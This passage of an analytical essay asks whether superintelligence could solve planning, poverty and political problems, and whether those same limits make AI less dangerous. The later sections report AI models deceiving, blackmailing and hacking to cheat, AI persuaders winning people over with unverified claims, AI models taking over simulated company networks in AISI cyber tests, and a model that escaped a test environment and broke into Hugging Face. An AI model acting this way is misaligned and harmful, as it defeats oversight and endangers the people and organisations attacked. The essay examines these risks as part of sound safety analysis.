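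Acemoglu (2023) thought that even a very powerful language model might miss the kind of information Hayek had in mind. He added that markets might also fail to keep information decentralised, because AI developers are in the business of collecting it.

Many economists in the tradition of Mises and Hayek think AI changes very little. Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that computing can't replace competition as a way of discovering what to produce and how. The preprint *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* claims that people who think AI has made Hayek's argument obsolete misunderstand what kind of knowledge language models contain. Martinelli (2024) goes further in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, arguing that no AI technology could let planners do without entrepreneurs.

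These arguments are strongest for goods that nobody has invented yet. A linear programme chooses only among the products on its list, and in 1920 no list included television sets. Lange observed that the television industry created the demand for televisions, though he took this as a reason to plan investment centrally. Neither existing prices nor a computer with complete records of past purchases could have shown how many sets people would want.

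Martinelli's conclusion is too strong if it means that machines can't do what entrepreneurs do. AI systems can already suggest new products, and a planner could run thousands of these systems. To find out which products people want, the planner would still have to make some, offer them to people who were free to refuse, and stop making the ones that failed. A planned economy could do this, but it would take time, and officials would need a reason to admit that projects they favoured had failed.

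A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's blog accepts that a wholly planned economy is unlikely, but points out that society could still become far more centralised than it is now.

### Planning inside firms

Large companies already plan on a huge scale. Shalizi quotes a 1991 thought experiment in which Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green, because most people work inside organisations, where managers tell them what to do. If a retailer can decide centrally what to stock in thousands of shops, perhaps a government could plan a country's economy the same way.

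Mises had already answered a similar argument about state-owned companies. He called them an oasis of socialism in a market economy, because they could copy improvements from private competitors and use market prices in their accounts. The retailer likewise doesn't have to work out what a lorry or an hour of a driver's time is worth. It has a simple goal, profit, and if it plans badly enough, it will go bankrupt and competitors will take its customers. A government that planned everything would have no outside prices to use and no competitors to replace it.

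Companies show that planning can work on a large scale, and Shalizi expects people to be able to plan more things as computing power grows. A government could use the same methods to run a railway or a health service while buying its supplies at market prices.

### An economy full of AI

If planners had powerful AI, other people would probably have it too, and would use it to design more products, tailor them to individual customers and change them more often. Software developers who adopted AI tools already release 30 per cent more programs. Discussions of planning by AI usually leave out this change in the economy. If the work of calculating a plan grows as n³·⁵, where n is the number of quantities in the plan, doubling that number makes the calculation about 11 times as long. A planner whose computers double in speed every two years could keep up only if the number of quantities grew by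 no more than about 10 per cent a year.

With a method like Cockshott and Cottrell's, doubling the number of products would do little more than double the work, so the computer could easily keep up. The planner would have more trouble getting accurate data. Factory managers could use AI to write convincing false reports and to work out which ones would earn them the easiest targets. The planner could use AI to look for inconsistencies, but greater computing power would help both sides.

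Even with honest reports and a perfect computer, somebody has to decide what the products are worth. In the workshop, a sheet was worth three points and a towel was worth two. If the planners had valued a towel at four points, the best plan would have been 70 towels and no sheets. A national plan needs millions of these values, and people who disagree about their society's goals will disagree about them.

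## Why might social and political problems resist a faster and larger problem-solver?

Once planners have decided what a sheet and a towel are worth, a computer can find the best plan. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) argued that in public policy, deciding what things are worth is the hard part. They taught design and city planning at Berkeley when residents were protesting against the motorways and housing schemes that experts had designed for them. They called an equation or a chess problem "tame", because everyone can tell what the task is and whether somebody has done it. They called problems such as street crime "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil.

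### What is the poverty problem?

Experts explain poor people's low incomes in different ways. If a city has too few jobs, the remedy is to attract employers. If its people lack skills, the trouble may lie in the schools, and somebody has to find out where. Bad health might also be the cause. Each explanation already points to a remedy, so Rittel and Webber concluded that nobody can finish describing the problem before starting to solve it.

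A fast machine could follow up all these diagnoses at once and estimate how many families each one applied to. That would help, and Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* describes this part of the difficulty as "in fact treatable". But people also disagree about what poverty is. Many governments count a household as poor if its income is below 60 per cent of the median, the income of the household in the middle. Suppose the median is £30,000, so the poverty line is £18,000, and a family has £15,000. If every income doubles and prices stay the same, the family will have £30,000, but the line will rise to £36,000 and the family will still count as poor. If the line had stayed at £18,000, the family would no longer count as poor. So even if a superintelligence doubled everyone's income, people could still disagree about whether it had reduced poverty, and it couldn't settle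 that disagreement by calculating.

Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems. The table shows seven of them and what more thinking might add.

| Property | In the case of poverty | What faster or more plentiful thinking could do |
|---|---|---|
| The work has no natural end | Planners stop when money or patience runs out | Keep looking for improvements |
| Answers are better or worse, not true or false | Tenants and taxpayers judge a housing scheme differently | Predict who would gain and who would lose |
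| No test is final | Effects can last for generations | Notice side effects sooner |
| Every case is unique | A scheme that works in one city may fail in the next | Compare far more cities |
| Each problem is a symptom of another | Low pay may follow from bad schools, and bad schools from low local taxes | Trace more of the links |
| Several explanations fit | If poverty rises after new spending, supporters can say it would have risen more without it | Design trials that separate the explanations |
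| Planners have no right to be wrong | Families live with the results | Make fewer mistakes |

### Solutions that nobody has listed

Rittel and Webber also claimed that nobody can list all the possible solutions to a wicked problem, or even all the steps allowed in solving it. Their examples of ways to reduce street crime include disarming the police, repealing criminal laws, giving thieves free goods and shooting all criminals.

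The lack of a complete list of possible plans matters less than it seems to. Such a list would be finite if plans were limited in length, but it would be too long to be useful. A planner who finds a good policy can use it without knowing whether a better one exists, just as doctors cure people with existing drugs even though chemists can't prove that they have considered every possible drug.

A bigger obstacle is that social problems have no agreed set of permitted moves. A chess program can reject an illegal move because the rules cover every case. A machine that had to reduce street crime would easily learn that it may not kill people. It would have more trouble working out whether it may put cameras on every corner or make prison sentences much longer, because people disagree about both. Laws and constitutions rule out some options, but people can vote to change those rules. A machine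 that produced a million proposals would give voters and courts more to judge.

### Only one attempt

A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then restore the neighbourhood. Rittel and Webber therefore described every attempt at a wicked problem as a "one-shot operation", with no chance to learn by trial and error. They said the same of schools, since an experimental curriculum still affects pupils when they are adults.

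Governments have run experiments on poverty. Between 1994 and 1998, the American government's Moving to Opportunity programme enrolled about 4,600 poor families from public housing in five cities. A lottery decided which families received vouchers to rent elsewhere, and some could use the vouchers only in neighbourhoods with little poverty. Adults who moved became healthier in some ways but did not earn more, so for years the programme seemed to have failed to raise incomes. In 2015, the economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues reported that children who had moved before they were 13 were earning about 31 per cent more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families had received no voucher. Children who moved when they were older did not gain.

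Planners can learn by trial and error, but a superintelligence testing whether housing vouchers raise children's later earnings would also have had to wait for the children to grow up. It might have shortened the wait by finding an early sign of those earnings, as doctors found early signs of whether HIV drugs worked. It would still not have known what would happen if millions of families received vouchers. Rents would rise in the places they moved to, and those neighbourhoods would change. A small trial can't reveal these effects, so using a policy everywhere is partly a new experiment.

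### How wicked are wicked problems?

The political scientist B. Guy Peters argued in 2017 that few problems have all ten properties of a wicked problem, and that scholars had stretched the term to cover almost anything difficult. In 2019 Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe rejected the division between tame and wicked problems altogether. They thought it relied on comparing politics with an idealised picture of science, in which every problem is clearly stated from the start. In their view, problems differ in degree of difficulty, depending partly on how far apart people's opinions are.

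Rittel and Webber's own examples support the critics. They praised earlier professionals for paved streets, clean water, sewers and the near disappearance of dreaded diseases, and called these relatively easy problems. But sewers did not seem easy in the 1850s. Londoners argued for years about who should plan and pay for them, until the smell of the Thames in summer 1858 drove Parliament to act. If people call problems tame once somebody has dealt with them, the problems they still call wicked will always look insoluble.

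People can also make progress on a problem without agreeing on how to define it. The share of the world's population in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth in 2019, while economists still disagreed about where to set the poverty line. Much of the fall came from economic growth in China and other parts of Asia. A superintelligence that helped poor countries grow faster could do a great deal of good in the same way. Rittel and Webber give good reasons to doubt that it would ever solve the problem to everyone's satisfaction, but those reasons don't show that it would achieve little.

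### Three voters and three plans

Suppose the three members of a city council agree on what poverty is and have narrowed the choice to cash grants, job training or housing, but rank these plans differently.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Cash | Training | Housing |
| Ben | Training | Housing | Cash |
| Cara | Housing | Cash | Training |

Ann and Cara prefer cash to training, Ann and Ben prefer training to housing, and Ben and Cara prefer housing to cash. Whichever plan the council adopts, a two-to-one majority would prefer another one. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785.

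If the council votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the chair can choose the result. To get housing, she holds the vote between cash and training first. Cash wins and then loses to housing. A machine that set the agenda would have the same power, and anyone who checked its vote count would find no error.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better voting rule could avoid such trouble. He wanted a rule that turns the voters' rankings into a ranking for the group and meets these conditions:

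- It works for every possible combination of rankings and never produces a cycle.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order for any two options depends only on how voters rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that when there are at least two voters and three options, no rule meets all four.

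More computing can't get round this, just as it can't find a way to cover the cut chessboard with dominoes. The theorem applies to every rule, including any that a superintelligence might invent. In the smallest case, two voters each rank three options. Each voter has six possible rankings, which gives 36 combinations. A rule assigns one of six group rankings to each combination, so there are 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, possible rules even without allowing ties. In 2009 Pingzhong Tang and Fangzhen Lin used a computer to rule out all the rules for this case and proved by hand that the larger cases follow.

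The theorem is a much smaller problem in practice, because a rule that goes wrong for even one combination of rankings counts as a failure. If three voters each ranked three options at random, they would produce a cycle one time in 18. With a very large number of voters, it would happen about 9 per cent of the time. Real elections seem to produce cycles less often, since people's opinions aren't random. For example, if the council's three members want to spend £2 million, £5 million and £9 million, and each prefers amounts closer to his or her own, £5 million will beat any other figure.

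People can also compromise. Suppose each council member values a first choice at ten points, a second at four and a last at nothing, and the value of a plan rises in proportion to the money spent on it. Dividing the money equally is then worth about 4.7 points to each member. That is better than getting a second choice, so the equal split beats each of the three plans by two votes to one. The split isn't completely stable, because Ann and Ben would both gain if the council moved some of the housing money to training, and Cara could then offer one of them a different deal. But most councils eventually accept a reasonable compromise and turn to the next item.

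### When people have to use the remedy

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought inventions could often save politicians from having to change people's behaviour. In his 1966 essay *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, he called these inventions technological fixes. Making cars safer, for example, is easier than making everyone drive well. He argued that mass production had done more to reduce poverty than attempts to share wealth fairly, because it had made enough for nearly everybody. He thought technology could give reformers more options and more time, but he didn't think it could replace politics.

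Another of his examples was the intrauterine contraceptive device, which requires one decision from a couple instead of one every day. India had begun a large campaign in 1965 to fit these devices. The number fitted each year soon fell, as women reported bleeding and clinics offered little follow-up care.

In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson offered three rules for judging where a technological fix is likely to work. The technology itself should produce most of the effect that solves the problem. People should be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. And research should improve a standard technique that already works, because it is much less likely to succeed if it starts from nothing.

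Smallpox vaccination passes all three tests. The vaccine acts inside the body in much the same way whoever gives it, and health workers can count the cases that remain. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the disease was killing about two million people a year. The campaign's freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and new vaccinators quickly learned to use the forked needle. The last natural case occurred in 1977. By contrast, Sarewitz and Nelson pointed out that no method of teaching children to read works so reliably, because the results depend so much on the teacher, the pupil and the school.

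Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, 181 years before the last naturally occurring case. Better technology helped eradicate the disease, and so did surveillance teams, money and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Even if a superintelligence had invented the vaccine in an afternoon, it would still have needed people to deliver it.

Climate change is harder, because each country pays for its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else. In a group of ten countries, for example, each country's cuts might cost it 3 and bring a benefit of 1 to every country, itself included. If all ten cut emissions, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. A country that refuses while the other nine cut gets 9 and pays nothing. Each country therefore does better by refusing, whatever the others do, but if they all refuse, they all get nothing.

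Economists have known for decades that putting a price on carbon is a remedy for climate change, and more than 3,500 American economists signed a statement supporting a carbon tax in 2019. Yet by 2025, carbon prices covered only about 28 per cent of the world's emissions. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government, which more research into carbon pricing would not have prevented.

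But an invention could lower the cost. If cutting emissions cost each country less than 1 instead of 3, each would gain by doing it even if no others did, so they would no longer need an agreement. This has begun to happen with electricity, where the cost of power from new large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. This is the best example I know of to support Weinberg's view, because engineers have made a political problem smaller without anyone having to win the political argument.

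Evgeny Morozov has a different objection, which applies even when such fixes work. In his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, he criticised "solutionism", the habit of treating complicated social situations as neat problems with computable answers. One of his examples was BinCam, a rubbish bin that photographed what people threw away and posted the pictures on Facebook. It might well have increased recycling, but Morozov worried that people would sort their rubbish to impress others and stop thinking about why recycling mattered.

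Weinberg suggested cheap air conditioners for poor districts because riots tended to break out in hot weather. Morozov's point applies well here, because the air conditioners might have prevented riots but would also have let officials blame the heat for anger about housing, jobs and the police. It applies badly to smallpox, since hardly anyone would say that the vaccine distracted people from a deeper problem. The danger depends on whether people would still see a problem after the fix had worked.

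### Can AI help people agree?

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills, so such a system might bring people together as well as invent things. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* notes that enthusiasts rarely explain how these skills would solve problems like poverty. Experiments with existing AI give some idea of what an AI's social skills might do.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In small groups, usually of five, people in Britain privately wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings to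 choose a few statements, which the members then ranked themselves. The members criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it.

In all, 5,734 people took part. In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for statements the group liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced negotiator.

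Groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The average rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five can raise the score by 40, so the average rise equals one such change in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions.

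The researchers then ran three weekly sessions with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Nobody had to give up money or carry out a decision. People may also have endorsed a statement because it described their disagreement fairly.

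The Habermas Machine doesn't escape Arrow's theorem. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that it can combine rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that drops Arrow's third condition, so a third statement can affect the order of the other two. An earlier version instead used the strength of each person's preferences. That makes compromises easier to find, but it requires comparing how strongly different people feel and rewards those who exaggerate.

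They also suggest a way to include 1,000 people. The machine would find common ground at 100 tables of ten, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. People could check the result at each stage, but the seating could greatly affect the outcome. If each stage followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 people could win by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six groups.

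Faster computation does little to speed up deliberation among people. An AI mediator writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes, but discussing one question still takes about 15 minutes because people have to read, write and rank. A machine a million times faster would save only those few seconds. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participation "remains bounded by human attention" and proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would remove the delay, but people who had taken no part in the discussion might not accept what their representatives agreed.

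Later experiments with other AI systems have been less encouraging. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay (2025) asked 281 groups to choose a city for a sporting event. The members had to pool what they knew to find the best one. An AI facilitator got them to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the final choice.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide real money among charities after five-minute discussions. The AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the shares that some charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator and said it made the discussion more inclusive, although the transcripts showed that people still contributed about as unequally as before. Longer discussions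 might have gone better, since five minutes is a short time to change anyone's mind.

Some people may not want to take part in discussions run with AI. In a survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), people were less willing to join such a discussion than one run by humans, and they expected it to be worse. Most of them had probably never tried one, so their views could change.

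Others object to the aim of maximising agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to do this may work against real deliberation, because Habermas himself did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. A group that ends up divided but understands why may have had a better discussion than one that endorses a vague statement.

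### Winning the argument

A superintelligence with a good plan might try to talk people into it instead of looking for common ground. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well current AI does this. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, typed messages to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved these ratings on average, compared with those of people who had chatted about something neutral.

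| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and the professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

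Speed clearly matters in this case. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The extra speed seems to have helped by letting the AI make more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down.

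But the claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information. The AI would presumably have been about as good at persuading people to support a bad policy as a good one. Persuasion might help people adopt a remedy for climate change or poverty, but it doesn't show that the remedy works. A rival could also use the same software to argue the other side.

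The effects faded too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. The effects of repeated conversations might last longer, but nobody has tested that yet. The participants were also paid to keep chatting, while voters at home can leave the conversation at any time.

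### Solving a problem or imposing an answer

In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, and they could criticise or reject them. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers had chosen the conclusion beforehand, and participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. Honest campaigners also argue for fixed conclusions, but this becomes manipulation when the persuader misleads people or takes advantage of their inability to check what it says. The charity experiment shows how hard it can be for people in a discussion to tell the difference. The facilitators were supposed to help people agree, but they also changed where the money went, and participants trusted the process more under the same conditions.

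A powerful system could also give orders instead of persuading people. A rule that always copies one person's ranking meets Arrow's other three conditions and avoids Condorcet's cycles. India's government tried something close to rule by order to slow population growth. In 1976 and 1977, during a state of emergency, it sterilised more than eight million people, many of them under pressure or by force. Voters removed the government in March 1977, and the campaign damaged trust in family planning for years. Indian women now have about two children each on average, and most of the decline in births per woman came later, as incomes and girls' education improved and couples chose smaller families.

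Whether a policy solves a problem or imposes an answer depends largely on whether people can find out what is happening, argue against it and reverse it. It can't depend on everyone agreeing, because every law imposes something on the people who voted against it. Australians who disliked the carbon price did all three within two years. A machine able to stop them could have kept the price, and emissions would probably have been lower, but voters would no longer have been making the decision.

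## Do these limits make a superintelligence less dangerous?

A machine that overruled voters on carbon prices might still mean well, but many people who fear a catastrophe imagine one whose goals leave no room for humanity. Some of their scenarios rest on the same assumption as the most optimistic forecasts, that a fast enough mind can overcome any obstacle, whether it is cancer, poverty or people trying to switch the machine off. If large search spaces, slow experiments and unpredictable societies make it less likely that a superintelligence could end cancer or poverty, they may also make a catastrophe less likely.

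Heylighen thinks these limits almost rule out the danger. He argues against Bostrom's story of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. The story relies on two ideas. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal, however silly. The second, the convergence of instrumental goals, is that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine would pursue them and eliminate whatever got in its way.

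### A list without an end

To eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, the machine would have to know what they all were. Heylighen's partial list includes every person alive now or in the future, hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots, software bugs and nesting birds. The machine would then have to find the best response to each one in all circumstances, and check how the responses affected each other. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust, and replacing the metal with concrete brings concrete rot. With only 100 obstacles and ten possible responses to each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than the 10⁹³ bits that Bremermann's Earth-sized computer could have processed.

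In Heylighen's account, animals manage without such lists because evolution has given them many separate preferences rather than a single goal. A dislike of bitter tastes, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. These preferences also direct attention, so the animal notices food and predators and ignores most of the landscape. Heylighen concludes that values are part of what makes a mind intelligent, because without them it couldn't tell which facts matter. A single-minded machine, such as one that cared only about paperclips, would lack this help and run into the frame problem, so it couldn't be intelligent.

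Heylighen also sees no reason for a language model to want power. Natural selection favoured animals that competed successfully for food and mates, whereas developers keep the models that users find helpful. Language models learn to continue texts that people wrote, so they absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. He argues that a model asked for a plan to maximise paperclip production would have zero probability of suggesting human flesh as a raw material.

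### Coping without the list

Heylighen's own paper contains a good objection to this argument. He gives two examples of physically uncomputable tasks: eliminating all obstacles to a goal, and finding the best possible 500-word answer to a question. Language models write useful answers every day without ever having found the best of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. He explains that they avoid searching all the possibilities by choosing a few plausible words at a time. A machine could treat obstacles the same way, preparing for the likely ones and dealing with the rest as they arose. Paperclip manufacturers already cope with rust, power cuts and late deliveries without a list of everything that could go wrong.

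Combinatorial explosion therefore rules out a perfect optimiser but not a good one, so Heylighen's conclusion depends on his other claim, that a machine learns what is relevant by learning human values. Current language models may well have learned it this way, but a system can know what is relevant without caring about people. AlphaGo Zero learned from wins and losses alone which moves deserved attention. Heylighen could fairly reply that Go is far simpler than the real world. The emperors and dictators he mentions are a harder case for him, because they had the full set of evolved human preferences and knew very well which people they needed as supporters and which it would be useful to kill.

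Developers also now reward models for completing tasks as well as for predicting text. This can favour any step that works, as it did when AlphaEvolve squeezed the corners of its polygon together. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* lists deception, blackmail and cheating by hacking software among the behaviours that researchers have already seen in AI models, so Heylighen's estimate of zero looks too low.

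Amodei agrees with Heylighen that AI models are not single-minded. He thinks they inherit a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training texts, and he rejects the argument that they will inevitably seek power. But he thinks a model could be dangerous without having a single goal. Training can go wrong in many strange ways, and some of the results could be coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or take an argument about cruelty to animals so far that it decided humanity should die. He calls this a real risk, but he doesn't think it is inevitable or that theory alone shows it to be probable.

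### Better than the opponent

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, even though nobody can say in advance how. A beginner who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win. The program only needs to find better moves than the beginner, not prepare for every possible game.

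Aaronson made the same point about complexity theory in a passage that Gwern quotes. He wrote that robots could defeat humanity without fast methods for every NP problem, as long as they were smarter than us, with imperfect heuristics that were better than the imperfect ones evolution gave us.

The chess comparison leaves out the important fact that both players start with equal forces. Even the best program will lose to a competent amateur if it starts with only its king and pawns. In a real conflict, people would start with the power stations, factories and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to make up for this disadvantage by getting people to work for it and by inventing technology that nobody else understands. Inventing that technology would require experiments, which would take time.

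Gwern argues that even a small advantage would matter, because advantages accumulate. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and although he thinks the extra neurons brought diminishing returns, people decide what happens to cats. He also points out that many achievements depend on a series of steps, so a slight improvement at every step can greatly improve the result. If each step of a 20-step plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole plan succeeds 12 per cent of the time. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the plan's success rate rises to 36 per cent, and at 99 per cent per step it reaches 82 per cent.

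The same arithmetic makes very long plans unreliable. A machine that succeeded at each step 99 per cent of the time would complete a 500-step plan less than once in a hundred attempts, unless it could retry failed steps. Gwern's argument shows that a small advantage can be decisive, but how much it helps depends on the length of the plan and on what happens after a mistake.

A superintelligence that can't solve every problem could still solve the few that a catastrophe requires. The optimists promise much more, and a machine that cured cancer but did nothing about poverty or the climate would leave most of that promise unfulfilled. A proof that no machine can solve everything therefore refutes the strongest version of the promise but has almost no bearing on a warning about one disaster. It would weaken the warning only if it applied to something required for that disaster.

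### The same obstacles from the other side

Harmful actors face the same large search spaces as everyone else, and a well-made cipher keeps out criminals as well as governments. But a harmful actor can often choose an easier problem. A doctor has to treat the disease the patient has, while a thief can try 1,000 companies and rob whichever one has been careless. If one company in a hundred has a weakness he can use, he will almost certainly find one. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* cites a British government finding that 88 per cent of security incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes. Attackers who know those routes can ignore most of the search space. An attacker who must break into one particular, well-run organisation has less of this advantage.

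The need to run experiments also slows harmful projects, though less than beneficial ones. A new drug has to be safe for nearly everyone who takes it, but people making a weapon face no such requirement and won't wait for an ethics committee. They still have to find out whether the weapon works. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed. It also had to work in secret, which rules out many of the ways ordinary laboratories learn from each other.

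How much an attacker needs to predict depends on what it wants. An attacker who only wants a blackout doesn't need to know exactly what will happen, because an electricity grid can fail in many more ways than it can run properly. Ruling a country requires more precise predictions, because the country has to keep working and its people have to keep obeying. The ruler could correct mistakes along the way, as a central bank does, but would face the same delays and missing information as any other planner.

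The clearest difference is that an attacker doesn't need people's consent, whereas patients can refuse to join a drug trial and Australian voters could get rid of a carbon price. Even persuasion suits an attacker better. In the experiments with British participants, most of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared within months. That matters little to a fraudster who needs to be believed for only ten minutes, but it is a serious drawback for a government that needs lasting support for a tax.

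However, a superintelligence that ignored consent would make enemies. Cancer cells may become resistant to a drug, but they can't discover the researchers' plans and organize against them, as people can. Once people noticed an attack, they could disconnect computers, freeze bank accounts and use other AI systems against the machine. A harmful machine would have to hide from them or defeat them, while a helpful one would have far fewer opponents.

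### Attacks on simulated companies

Computer attacks are the best place to measure these differences. An attacker can test many ideas almost immediately, can easily recognise a successful break-in, and doesn't need the owner's consent. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI systems can take them over.

One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI to complete all 32, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16 and never finished, so a moderate gain in the average was enough to go from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, as Gwern's argument would suggest. AISI's *How fast is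 autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version a month later. The table also includes results from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | AI model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
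| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

If the 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, three successes in ten would correspond to a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each step, and six in ten to 98.4 per cent. The real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows that a small improvement at each step could double the overall success rate. The samples are also so small that, if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 37 per cent of the time.

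No one was defending the first two networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had much stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which gives 95 per cent confidence that its success rate on this network is above about 78 per cent.

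Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built some of their own tools. Kelly's objection to thinkism has little force here, because these experiments were quick. Heylighen's objection also has little force here, because the models found ways past the obstacles they met without having a complete list of them.

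The test was still easier than a real attack in several ways. Help Net Security notes that no person or AI was watching the network and responding, that one important protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against helping with attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But AISI believes that the models can probably do more than it saw, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

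Some problems also remain too hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, in tests on real systems, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and left 140 unsolved. Those failures might not hinder an attacker who could choose which of the 226 targets to attack.

Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do, but somebody then has to approve the repair, pay for it and perhaps take an old system out of service. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours, and admits that none of its advice is new. Many organisations have known for years what they should do and haven't done it. The human delays that slow helpful uses of AI therefore also slow defence, while attackers can avoid most of them.

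AI is already increasing the number of cyberattacks outside the laboratory. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of the rise may come from victims recognising and reporting such attacks more often. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change the speed and scale of attacks much more than the attackers' goals. But people don't always direct the attacks. In July 2026 an AI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's network, according to Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026).

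### Beyond software

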